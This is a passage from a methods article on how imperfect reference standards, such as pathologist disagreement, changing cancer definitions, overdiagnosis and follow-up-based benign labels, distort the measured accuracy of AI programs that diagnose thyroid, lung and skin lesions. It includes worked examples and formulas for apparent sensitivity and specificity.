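Agreement was much lower for skin. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, asked 187 pathologists from ten states to read 48 biopsies each from a set of 240 moles and melanomas. Three specialists in skin pathology had already read all 240 separately, then agreed on a diagnosis for each during six full-day meetings around a microscope with several eyepieces, as Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns*. Because pathologists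 use dozens of terms for these lesions, the researchers sorted the terms into five classes by the treatment each would lead to. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again without knowing they were the same.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same class on second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% | 77% |
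| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma that has not invaded | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The third column groups lesions by the panel's diagnosis, and the fourth groups them by the pathologist's own first reading. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms.

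Separating only invasive from non-invasive lesions helps much less in the skin than in the breast. By the published counts, pathologists put 1,359 of their 4,452 readings of invasive melanomas (31%) into a non-invasive class. They classified non-invasive lesions as invasive in only 165 of 4,524 readings (3.6%). Disagreement stayed above 40% in the three middle classes when the researchers replaced the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common one, so the choice of panel did not explain it.

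In ordinary practice, about 83% of these skin lesions belong to class I, and Elmore and colleagues estimate that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses. The errors matter more to a researcher collecting cancers. Of the patients whom a single pathologist places in the two invasive classes, a panel would move about 16% down to class I or II. A researcher who takes labels for skin photographs from routine pathology reports will therefore label some moles as melanomas.

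### When the definition of cancer changes

A label can also depend on when the pathologist wrote it. Until 2016, pathologists classed one type of thyroid tumour as a papillary carcinoma even when it had stayed entirely inside its capsule. An international group of experts then renamed the tumours that stay inside their capsule "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP, dropping the word "carcinoma" because these tumours very rarely return or spread after removal.

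In the invented study of 100 thyroid nodules, the program marked 18 of 20 cancers and 16 of 80 benign nodules as positive. Suppose three of the 18 cancers it caught were tumours that pathologists would now call NIFTP. Under the new definition, the program caught 15 of 17 cancers and marked 19 of the 83 other nodules as positive. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, its specificity from 80% to 77%, and its positive predictive value from 53% to 44%, although the program and the slides are the same. Researchers who pool cases from before and after 2016 therefore need someone to reread the older slides.

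A pathologist must rule out invasion to diagnose NIFTP and, as with follicular tumours, this cannot be done from loose cells. Li and Wang describe a slide-reading program that separated NIFTP from other papillary tumours with an AUC of 0.99 in 107 selected cases. The comparison did not test whether the program could do the harder task of distinguishing NIFTP from a tumour with similar nuclei that has broken through its capsule.

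Definitions can also drift without any announcement, so that more lesions count as cancer. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread skin lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They classed about a third of the lesions originally called abnormal moles as melanomas. Diagnoses also vary with training. According to the same article, specialists in skin pathology choose melanoma more often than general surgical pathologists do when deciding between a severely abnormal mole and a thin melanoma.

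### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, draws on earlier work to explain why this differs from a false positive. Further investigation can show that a false positive was a mistake, but an overdiagnosed lesion meets the pathological criteria for the disease, so it counts as a true positive in a two-by-two table.

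A study that uses pathology alone cannot distinguish a useful program from one that mainly finds harmless cancers. Suppose two programs each find 18 of 20 thyroid cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. One misses two tiny tumours that would never have grown, and the other misses two that are about to spread. A pathologist can see some signs that a tumour is aggressive, but once a surgeon has removed it, nobody can observe how it would have developed.

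Li and Wang give the example of several programs that predict from scans taken before surgery whether a patient's neck lymph nodes contain cancer. Researchers label a patient positive if the pathologist finds any tumour in any removed node. A program trained this way may mostly detect microscopic deposits in patients whose nodes seemed clear. The American Thyroid Association's 2025 guideline advises against removing the central neck nodes as a precaution in most patients with small, noninvasive papillary thyroid cancers and no sign of spread. Such a program could match the pathology very well and still have no proven benefit for patients.

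### AI programs that read the slides

Researchers can check an ultrasound program against tissue, but a program that diagnoses disease from scanned tissue slides already uses tissue as its input. The reference diagnoses therefore usually come from pathologists who look at the same slides or at others from the same specimen. These pathologists are an expert panel, with the same weaknesses as a panel of radiologists who read the same radiograph as the program.

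McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, reviewed 100 studies of AI programs that analyze pathology slides. The reference standard was a pathologist's assessment, special staining or both, and many studies described it only as "pathologist annotations" or "labels". In the 48 studies the reviewers could combine, mean sensitivity was 96.3% and mean specificity 93.3%. These figures mostly measure agreement with pathologists, so they can't be compared with the sensitivity of an ultrasound program tested against surgical pathology. The reviewers found that 99% of the studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or a doubt about how well the study applied to practice.

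Some labels are even less directly tied to the disease. Ghezloo and colleagues trained a program to find the important regions of a skin slide, using maps of where pathologists had spent time looking as ground truth. They left out readings more than one class away from the panel's diagnosis, so the program learned the viewing habits of pathologists who largely agreed with the panel.

The choice of reference experts can change an AI program's measured accuracy. Pathologists rate the amount of HER2 on a stained breast cancer slide as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) had 20 pathologists score 200 cases with and without an AI program, three weeks apart. Five other experts supplied the reference scores. The program helped the 20 readers agree with one another, but its measured accuracy depended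 heavily on which experts were on the reference panel. *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, a preprint on the same program, reports that agreement between pathologists fell below 70% in a significant fraction of cases.

Researchers can get a higher figure by testing only on slides where the experts agree. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence solution* (2024), another HER2 program agreed with the reference on 92.1% of slides, but that reference required at least four of five specialists to give the same score. The specialists' average agreement across all 120 slides in the study was 72.4%. The boundary between low scores now matters more because newer drugs may help patients whose tumours have little HER2. *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*, in ASCO AI in Oncology, quotes a research team as writing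 that "no universally accepted reference standard" exists for these low levels.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared readers' judgments with a program's fixed answers. The program had decided whether it detected a cell nucleus at each of 1,144 selected spots on breast cancer slides from five patients. Five readers had judged the same spots twice, first without computer suggestions and later with suggestions from a different program. Their average agreement with the fixed program was 54.7% both times, but 1,018 of the 5,188 paired readings (19.6%) had switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it. The average stayed the same because 515 readings switched in one direction and 503 in the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

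Olayinka then estimated how often the program would agree with a new reader of similar skill. For readings without suggestions, the estimate ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on assumptions that could not be tested with the data, for example about whether the program and the readers tend to find the same nuclei difficult. Leaving out one slide at a time moved the results by 13 to 15 percentage points. The study had only five readers and five slides, and detecting nuclei is a narrower task than diagnosing cancer, but the width of the range is a reason not to report a single agreement figure.

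Disagreement between pathologists who grade prostate biopsies also makes it hard to compare one program's results across hospitals. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system, which is based on how disordered the tumour's growth looks. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, cite kappa values between pathologists of 0.30 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a program scores worse at a hospital in Poland than at one in Sweden, it may have failed on unfamiliar slides, or the Polish pathologists may grade differently.

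In Mulliqi and colleagues' protocol, one lead pathologist regrades a representative subset of slides from every group of patients, and the program is also compared with each hospital's own grades. If the program agrees equally well with the lead pathologist everywhere, differences in local grading probably explain any uneven agreement with the hospitals' grades. This makes the reference standard consistent but cannot show that it is correct. If the lead pathologist grades a certain growth pattern too severely, a program that does the same will score well at every hospital. Mulliqi and colleagues accordingly say they aim to measure concordance between the program and pathologists.

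### Whether cancer has a gold standard

In 2019, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that there is no gold standard for diagnosing cancer. Pathologists diagnose it from how tissue looks, but they disagree with one another, and some lesions that look like cancer never cause harm. A program trained on pathologists' labels would have the same problems, and could increase overdiagnosis by finding more small lesions.

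To diagnose myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, doctors count plasma cells, which normally must make up at least 10% of the marrow. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a professional convention. On this view, a study that scores a program against the specialists' labels measures how well it agrees with a convention.

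But an imaging study can use an imperfect standard if it is more accurate than image reading and makes different mistakes. The pathologists in the 2015 study comfortably met that test for invasive breast cancer, matching the panel on 96% of readings with one slide and no help. By contrast, Duggan and colleagues' panels of radiologists agreed poorly on whether a chest radiograph showed a nodule at all, although that study measured agreement differently. Gitau's argument also fits borderline cells better than advanced disease, where a patient's decline is evidence that does not depend on any convention.

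Adamson and Welch's objection is strongest when the index test must distinguish between lesions that pathologists disagree about. The main use of a skin program is to tell early melanoma from an unusual mole, and *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports 50% agreement between pathologists in distinguishing a severely abnormal mole from a thin melanoma. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls histopathology the "14-karat gold standard" for such lesions, meaning that it is an imperfect reference. A single pathology report is therefore a weak label for these lesions, and researchers need several pathologists per lesion and a record of how they voted.

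Surgical pathology is much better evidence than an ultrasound panel on whether a thyroid nodule contains a papillary carcinoma. It is less reliable on whether a tumour is NIFTP or has just begun to invade. It cannot show whether a 6 mm carcinoma would ever have grown, so researchers have to follow patients who keep their nodules to find out.

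## Follow-up as evidence that a nodule is benign

Most nodules are harmless, and doctors avoid operating on people just to prove it. *Performance of lung cancer prediction models for screening-detected, incidental and biopsied pulmonary nodules* (2025) reports that 95% of indeterminate lung nodules turn out to be benign, and lists illness, death, expense and anxiety among the harms of a biopsy. Pathologists rarely examine thyroid nodules either. *Natural history and long-term follow-up of incidental thyroid nodules on CT imaging* describes about 150 people whose CT scans happened to show one. Eight had a needle biopsy during follow-up and three had half of the thyroid removed, and none of the samples showed cancer.

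A study that accepted only surgical tissue would lose most of its benign nodules. Ding, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS*, tested an ultrasound program on 389 thyroid nodules. Surgeons had removed all 226 of the cancers but only 24 of the 163 benign nodules. The researchers counted the other 139 as benign because a needle sample had shown benign cells and the nodule had stayed the same size on at least two consecutive follow-up visits. Most benign nodules therefore had a different reference standard from the cancers (differential verification). With surgical tissue alone, however, the researchers would have had to estimate specificity from the 24 benign nodules that doctors had some reason to remove.

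### What researchers accept instead of tissue

A nodule that disappears without treatment is very unlikely to have been a cancer, whereas patches of infection or inflammation often clear up. *Malignancy estimation of Lung-RADS criteria for subsolid nodules on CT* covers 1,783 hazy, low-risk lung nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening in people who had smoked heavily. Of the 1,739 nodules that the researchers counted as benign, 523 (30%) had disappeared by a later scan.

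For nodules that remain, researchers usually rely on stable size, customarily over two years for the lung. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* counted a lung nodule as benign if it had vanished, or had kept its size or shrunk over at least two years. A nodule with shorter follow-up and no pathology was "indeterminate", unless it looked like a typical lymph node. *Classification of Pulmonary Nodules*, a test of an AI program for PET/CT scans, also used two years but accepted one year if the nodule's estimated volume had changed by less than 25% and its doubling time was over 600 days. In *Comparing modalities for risk assessment in patients with pulmonary lesions*, a panel of three lung specialists accepted 12 months of stability if they had no remaining suspicion of cancer. The researchers justified the shorter period with earlier studies in which a stable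 first year predicted a stable second year. A nodule with 15 months of unchanged scans could therefore be benign in one of these studies and indeterminate in another.

Researchers can also look for the patient in a cancer registry. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, sent a hospital's list of CT patients to the organisation that runs the Dutch national registry. They took their benign nodules from patients scanned in 2016 and 2017 who had no cancer of any kind in the registry by 2021, and they also required two years of follow-up or histology. A registry includes patients who went to another hospital for treatment. The Dutch one covers about 95% of the cancers diagnosed in the country, and the missing 5% causes few wrong benign labels because cancers are rare among small nodules. At two Dutch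 hospitals, 68 of 6,301 nodules measuring 5 to 15 mm were early lung cancers. If the registry held 95% of such cancers, there would be about four more among the other 6,233 nodules.

A registry entry links a diagnosis to a patient, though, not to a particular nodule. In *Clinical Outcomes of Ground-Glass Nodules Detected in a CT Lung Cancer Screening*, Hammer, Schulz and Byrne (2026) followed people in a screening programme who had ground-glass nodules, which look like a faint haze on CT. All ten deaths from lung cancer came from solid nodules unrelated to the ground-glass ones. As with a pathology report, a researcher could easily attach the diagnosis to the wrong nodule. To prevent this, Dinnessen and colleagues gave a radiologist the registered location and type of each tumour and asked them to find the matching nodule on earlier scans. They excluded any patient whose tumour the radiologist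 could not find.

Papers sometimes fail to distinguish these kinds of evidence. Kumar, Chung and colleagues (2015), in *Discovery Radiomics for Pathologically-Proven Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Prediction*, trained a program on 97 patients from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans, and described the labels as pathologically proven. But the collection's diagnoses came from biopsy, surgery, disease progression or two years of stable size, so some of the 28 patients in the benign group may not have had tissue taken. *Clinical Correlates of Incidental Probable Benign Pulmonary Nodules* is more careful, calling its two-year-stable nodules benign for convenience but noting that "probable benign" would be more precise without histology.

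### Why two years, and which lung cancers pass the test

The two-year period is based on how fast lung cancers usually grow. The volume of a round nodule rises with the cube of its diameter, so a nodule that doubles in volume becomes only 26% wider (1.26³ ≈ 2). According to *Solitary pulmonary nodule and 18F-FDG PET/CT. Part 1*, malignant nodules generally take between 20 and 300 days to double in volume. If the 12 mm nodule from the earlier example were a cancer at the slow end of that range, it would measure about 16 mm after one year and 21 mm after two. If it still measures 12 mm after two years, its doubling time must be well over 730 days, which makes cancer unlikely.

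A short follow-up is much weaker evidence that a nodule is benign. After three months, the same cancer would measure 12.9 mm, and a radiologist could easily attribute the extra millimetre to measurement error.

Some cancers also have doubling times longer than the usual range. With a doubling time of 800 days, a 12 mm cancer would reach 13.3 mm after one year and 14.8 mm after two. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, a recommendation from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, defines growth at 12 months or later as a doubling time below 500 days. Where software cannot measure the volume, the average diameter must increase by more than 1.5 mm within a year. This cancer would meet neither criterion after one year.

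Radiologists have had doubts for decades about the rule that a nodule is benign if it stays stable for two years. In 1997, Yankelevitz and Henschke published a review titled *Does 2-year stability imply that pulmonary nodules are benign?* *The relative stability of the nodule for 2 years*, part of a teaching case, explains that the rule comes from ordinary chest radiography. CT screening later revealed many slow-growing adenocarcinomas, which are often hazy and may not show up on a radiograph. The rule therefore works best for solid nodules.

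In the National Lung Screening Trial, one year of follow-up would have been too short to show that hazy nodules were benign. Of the 1,783 low-risk nodules, 44 proved to be cancers. Surgeons removed only eight of these within a year of the first scan, and twelve in the third year after it or later. If the researchers had stopped follow-up after one year, they could have labelled up to 36 of the cancers benign.

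*Guidelines for the management of pulmonary nodules detected by low-dose CT*, from the Japanese Society of CT Screening, recommends five years of scans for ground-glass (hazy) nodules under 15 mm. Some nodules grow even after that. The guideline cites a series of 235 hazy or partly solid nodules that had not changed in five years. Five of them later grew, although nobody in the series died of lung cancer or developed metastases. In another series, 56 of 977 purely hazy nodules developed a solid part, a sign of a more aggressive tumour, after an average of 3.8 years, and many of those 56 would have passed a two-year check.

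### Thyroid nodules: benign cells plus stable size

Thyroid researchers usually require a benign needle sample followed by some evidence of stability, often over a shorter period than for lung nodules. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2013), in *Thyroid Nodule with Benign Cytology*, accepted one year without growth. They defined growth as an increase of more than 50% in volume, or of more than 20% in at least two diameters with a minimum of 2 mm. The two limits are similar, since a nodule that grows by 20% in two directions gains 44% in volume. Under the diameter limit, the 18 mm thyroid nodule from the earlier example could reach 21 mm and still count as stable.

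The limits are wide because ultrasound measurements vary. *Rapid thyroid nodule growth is not a marker for well-differentiated thyroid cancer* cites evidence that volume measurements differ so much between examiners that a change of less than about 50% means little.

A larger problem is that growth hardly distinguishes thyroid cancers from benign nodules. The best evidence comes from *Long- versus short-interval follow-up of cytologically benign thyroid nodules* (Medici, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which studied 1,254 patients at a Boston hospital with 1,819 nodules that were larger than 1 cm and benign on a first needle sample. Doctors asked most of these patients to return after a year, but the patients came back between six months and 14 years later, so the researchers could compare short and long intervals.

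Medici and colleagues found that benign nodules often grew. Among those rechecked within a year, 30% had gained at least 15% in volume and 9% had gained at least 50%. Among those rechecked after more than four years, the figures were 52% and 35%. The number of cancers did not rise with the interval. There were seven in all, between 0.2% and 0.8% of the nodules in each group. By the first return visit, the cancers had grown by an average of 120% and the benign nodules by 109%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Medici and colleagues acknowledge that seven cancers are too few to rule out a modest difference.

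*The natural history of benign thyroid nodules* (2015) followed 992 patients in Italy with yearly ultrasound for five years. According to NEJM Journal Watch, about 11% of their 1,567 nodules grew by at least 50% in volume. The ASCO Post reports that five of the original nodules proved to be cancers, and only two of those five had grown.

Stable size is therefore stronger evidence of a benign nodule in the lung than in the thyroid. In the lung, it can be good evidence even without a tissue sample, because most cancers would have grown visibly. In the thyroid, most of the evidence comes from the benign cells in the sample, and an unchanged ultrasound a year later adds little. If researchers accept only stable nodules as benign, they exclude harmless ones that grew, unless a second sample or an operation confirms the diagnosis.

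### How often benign cytology proves wrong

The seven cancers that Medici and colleagues reported amount to 0.4% of the 1,819 nodules. This is a minimum, because surgeons removed only 29 nodules, and any cancers among the rest that caused no problems are still counted as benign.

All seven were follicular variants of papillary carcinoma, which grow in follicles like the tumours that needle samples cannot classify reliably. One had spread to a shoulder blade. Four of the others lay inside complete capsules with no recorded invasion, so pathologists might now class them as NIFTP, which no longer counts as cancer. Nobody in the cohort died of thyroid cancer over a median follow-up of 7.7 years.

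Zia-ul-Hussnain, Kgosidialwa and colleagues (2022), in *Is repeat fine needle aspiration required in thyroid nodules with initial benign*, report on 500 nodules with benign cytology at a Dublin hospital, followed for an average of just over six years. Seven patients turned out to have cancer, but two of these were tiny incidental cancers outside the sampled nodule, which leaves five missed cancers, or 1.0%. Only three of the seven patients had shown nodule growth.

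This figure also depends on how thoroughly doctors checked the nodules. They took a second needle sample from 208 nodules and removed nine others. They followed 92 by ultrasound alone and 191 only through clinical care, and Zia-ul-Hussnain and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out cancer in these 283. Counting the five cancers only against the 217 nodules that doctors sampled again or removed gives a rate of 2.3%. That probably overstates the rate for the remaining nodules, since doctors chose the more worrying ones to resample or remove.

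Choi and colleagues found a higher rate, with 12 cancers among 700 nodules (1.7%) from seven South Korean hospitals. Surgeons had removed 89 of the 700, a far larger share than in Boston, which may explain part of the difference. A second benign sample lowers the risk further but does not eliminate it. *Papillary thyroid carcinoma diagnosed after radiofrequency ablation of thyroid nodules* describes a patient whose nodules were benign on two separate needle samples and were treated with heat. The nodules grew back, and surgery then showed papillary carcinoma.

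### Eighteen hidden cancers among 900 benign nodules

Even an error rate of 1 or 2% can have a large effect on measured sensitivity. Suppose researchers test an AI program on 1,000 thyroid nodules. Pathologists have confirmed 100 cancers, and the program marks 90 of them as positive. The other 900 count as benign based on cytology and follow-up, and the program marks 90 of those as positive too. The study reports a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

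Now suppose that 18 of the 900 nodules labelled benign (2%) are undiscovered cancers, and that the program marked none of them. The program then found 90 of 118 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 76%. It cleared 792 of 882 benign nodules, so its true specificity is 89.8%. The original estimate of sensitivity was 14 percentage points too high, while the estimate of specificity was almost exactly right, because moving 18 nodules changes a group of 100 cancers much more than a group of 900 benign nodules.

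The assumption that the program marks none of the hidden cancers is pessimistic. In Choi and colleagues' series, eight of the 12 missed cancers had at least one suspicious feature on ultrasound, such as an irregular edge or tiny calcifications, and a program that reads ultrasound images would probably have marked many of them. If the program marks 12 of the 18 hidden cancers, its true sensitivity is 102 of 118, or 86%, but the study would count those 12 correct answers as false positives.

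The next table repeats the calculation for the error rates found in the three thyroid series.

| Share of "benign" nodules that are cancers | Hidden cancers among 900 | True sensitivity if the program marks none | True sensitivity if it marks two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Medici and colleagues) | about 4 | 87% | 89% |
| 1.0% (Zia-ul-Hussnain and colleagues) | 9 | 83% | 88% |
| 1.7% (Choi and colleagues) | about 15 | 78% | 87% |
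| 2.0% (the invented example) | 18 | 76% | 86% |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns. Doctors are more willing to resample a nodule that looks suspicious, so a cancer that looks harmless is more likely to go undiagnosed. A program is also likely to miss such a cancer.

Mistaking cancers for benign nodules distorts measured sensitivity less when a study contains many confirmed cancers. Ding and colleagues had 226 confirmed cancers and only 139 nodules that they called benign without surgery. The program found 196 of the 226 cancers, a sensitivity of 87%. Even if three of the 139 were cancers and the program missed all three, its sensitivity would fall only to 196 of 229, or 86%. Such mistakes can distort sensitivity much more in studies of ordinary patients, which have few cancers and many unoperated nodules.

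### A longer follow-up gives a different score

For lung nodules, the length of follow-up can change an AI program's measured performance even when the program, the scans and the patients stay the same. In *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk Stratification* (2025), Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues tested an AI program on the first scans of 4,146 participants in Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials, who had 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025), the researchers had trained the program on 16,077 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial. They compared it with PanCan, a statistical model that estimates risk from features of the patient and the nodule, and calculated the AUC for three periods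 of diagnosis.

| Cancers counted | AI, all nodules | PanCan, all nodules | AI, nodules of 5–15 mm | PanCan, nodules of 5–15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The decline from 0.98 to 0.94 understates the drop for late cancers, because the 0.94 figure averages early and late cancers together. If half of the 180 cancers were diagnosed in the first year, and the benign nodules used for comparison stayed the same, the AUC for the other half would be about 0.90.

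The follow-up period also affects how the two models compare. Across all nodules, the AI program was significantly better than PanCan for cancers diagnosed within two years, but not for those diagnosed within one year or over the whole screening period. Among nodules of 5 to 15 mm, where doctors most need help, it was better in all three periods.

Antonissen and colleagues also report that the program could place 68% of benign nodules in a low-risk group, compared with 47% for PanCan, while catching every cancer diagnosed within a year. The perfect sensitivity applies only to those first-year cancers, so a patient in the low-risk group could still have a cancer that doctors diagnosed in the third year.

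Cancers diagnosed long after a scan are harder for a program to detect on that scan. Some were already present but small or slow-growing, with few signs of malignancy. Others were too small to see or did not yet exist. The date of diagnosis alone does not show whether a cancer was visible on the scan. Suppose doctors find a 15 mm tumour three years after a scan. If it doubles in volume every 400 days, it measured about 8 mm at the time of the scan, and a program could fairly be expected to mark it. If it doubles every 100 days, it measured little more than 1 mm, and no reader could have recognised it as cancer.

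These invisible tumours matter most when researchers label whole patients, as screening studies commonly do. When researchers label each nodule on the first scan, a tumour that arises later elsewhere in the lung should not affect those labels, provided the researchers have matched the diagnosis to the correct location.

A short follow-up period has the opposite problem, since slow-growing cancers that are already visible have not yet been diagnosed. Researchers must then either exclude these nodules or count them as benign. Counting them as benign penalizes a program that correctly gives them high scores and rewards one that gives them low scores.

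The right follow-up period depends on the target condition. If the target is whether a nodule was malignant at the time of the scan, researchers can follow patients for several years and then have a radiologist look for each late cancer on the original scan, much as Dinnessen and colleagues did. If the target is whether a patient will be diagnosed with lung cancer within two years, the definition sets the period, and a cancer diagnosed in that time should count as a positive even if it was invisible on the scan.

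### Patients who do not come back

Every follow-up standard assumes that patients were actually followed up. In the National Lung Screening Trial data, 129 of the 1,739 benign low-risk nodules (7.4%) had no follow-up scan. Of the 57 patients in *Malignancy Risk Within Hyperfunctioning Thyroid Nodules* who did not have surgery, 41 had clinical follow-up and only 25 had another ultrasound. None of the 41 was diagnosed with thyroid cancer, but the outcomes of the other 16 are unknown.

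Researchers who exclude such patients may be left with an unusual group. Negro (2014), in *What Happens in a 5-Year Follow-Up of Benign Thyroid Nodules*, studied 249 patients who had completed five years of visits, after excluding 527 others because their nodules were smaller than 5 mm, they were lost to follow-up or they had made fewer than three visits. Medici and colleagues likewise counted only patients who returned for an ultrasound, so their figures would leave out anyone who felt well and stayed at home or had a cancer removed in another city.

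It is hard to say which way missing follow-up biases the results. The remaining group contains too many cancers if most missing patients are healthy, but too few if some went elsewhere because their nodule had become worrying. A registry search can find cancers treated at other hospitals, but not tumours that no doctor has diagnosed.

When follow-up is missing, researchers can at least avoid counting the nodule as benign. The lung specialists who accepted 12 months of stability typically labeled a case "nondiagnostic" if it had no 12-month scan. Counting nodules without follow-up as benign can greatly change a test's apparent accuracy. In *Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of Afirma GSC to ThyroSeq V3*, Dowell, Begum and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of gene tests for thyroid nodules with indeterminate cytology. One test, Afirma GSC, had a specificity of 42% among nodules that surgeons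 removed, but 86% when they also counted every unoperated nodule with a negative test as benign. Neither figure is a fair estimate for all patients. The first leaves out most of the test's correct negative results, because surgeons seldom remove nodules that test negative. The second assumes that every negative result in an unoperated nodule was correct.

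## How errors in the reference standard change measured accuracy

Expert panels, pathologists and follow-up all misclassify some patients, and a study then scores the AI program against a wrong answer for those patients. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) distinguishes a test's "apparent" sensitivity and specificity, which compare it with the reference standard, from its true values, which compare it with the patients' actual condition. In the invented series with 18 hidden cancers, the apparent sensitivity of 90% was too high. A different pattern of errors can make the apparent figure far too low.

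### When the program and the panel err independently

Suppose researchers test an AI program on 1,000 thyroid nodules, 200 malignant and 800 benign. The program's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 80%. The researchers have no tissue diagnoses, so they use a panel of radiologists as the reference standard. The panel has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly labels 160 of the 200 cancers malignant but also labels 80 of the 800 benign nodules malignant, so a third of its 240 malignant labels are wrong.

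The program and the panel make independent errors if the program is equally likely to mark a cancer whether the panel found or missed it, and equally likely to mark a benign nodule whether or not the panel called it cancer. The program then marks 90% of the cancers and 20% of the benign nodules, both among the nodules the panel called cancer and among those it called benign.

| Nodule is really | Panel's label | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
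|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Malignant | Benign | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Benign | Malignant | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Benign | Benign | 144 | 576 | 720 |

The researchers cannot see the first column. They know only the panel's labels, so their own table merges the rows that share a label.

| | Panel says malignant | Panel says benign |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 160 | 180 |
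| AI negative | 80 | 580 |
| Total | 240 | 760 |

The study reports a sensitivity of 160 out of 240, or 66.7%, and a specificity of 580 out of 760, or 76.3%. Most of the lost sensitivity comes from the panel's false alarms. The study counts 80 cancers as missed by the program, but 64 of them are benign nodules that the program correctly cleared. The 40 cancers that the panel missed reduce sensitivity much less. If the panel had found them too and still raised 80 false alarms, the program's sensitivity would have been 196 out of 280, or 70%. The cancers missed by the panel also lower the program's specificity, because the program correctly marks 36 of them and the study counts those as false positives.

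*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test misses half of all patients with the disease but never gives a false positive. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's sensitivity is measured correctly at 80%, because the patients the reference test detects are in effect a random half of the sick patients. The new test's measured specificity is too low, at 82.2%, because the sick patients the reference test misses are counted as healthy.

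The same steps give a formula for any study with independent errors. Let *p* be the prevalence, SeT and SpT the true sensitivity and specificity of the test, and SeR and SpR those of the reference standard. The reference standard correctly labels a proportion *p* × SeR of all patients positive and falsely labels a proportion (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR) positive. The sum of these proportions is the denominator of the formula for measured sensitivity. The numerator counts only the patients whom the test also marks positive, which is a share SeT of the first group and a share (1 − SpT) of the second.

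Apparent sensitivity = [*p* × SeT × SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − SpT)(1 − SpR)] ÷ [*p* × SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [*p*(1 − SeT)(1 − SeR) + (1 − *p*) × SpT × SpR] ÷ [*p*(1 − SeR) + (1 − *p*) × SpR]

For the 1,000 nodules, the numerator of the sensitivity formula is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.16 and the denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the measured sensitivity is again 66.7%.

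Apparent sensitivity is a weighted average. Of the nodules that the panel calls malignant, two-thirds are cancers, of which the program marks 90%, and one-third are benign, of which it marks 20%. Apparent sensitivity is therefore 66.7% (2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 20%). A test that is better than chance marks a larger share of cancers than of benign nodules, so including benign nodules in the malignant group lowers its apparent sensitivity. Including cancers in the benign group lowers its apparent specificity for the same reason, so independent errors in the reference standard always make such a test look worse than it is.

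Testing more patients makes the estimate of a test's accuracy more precise, but it does not remove the bias caused by errors in the reference standard. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients, drawing 200 random samples, with a prevalence of 30%. When the errors were independent, the uncorrected sensitivity was more than 10 percentage points too low in all three of their main scenarios. One scenario compared a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% with a reference standard that had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. The formula gives the test an apparent sensitivity of 53% in that scenario.

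### False alarms by the panel matter most when cancer is rare

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that measured sensitivity and specificity vary with disease prevalence when the reference standard contains errors, although researchers often treat them as fixed properties of a test. The next table gives the program's apparent sensitivity at different prevalences and panel specificities. The program's true sensitivity is always 90%, the panel always finds 80% of the cancers, and their errors are independent.

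| Share of nodules that are malignant | Panel specificity 99% | Panel specificity 95% | Panel specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| 20% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
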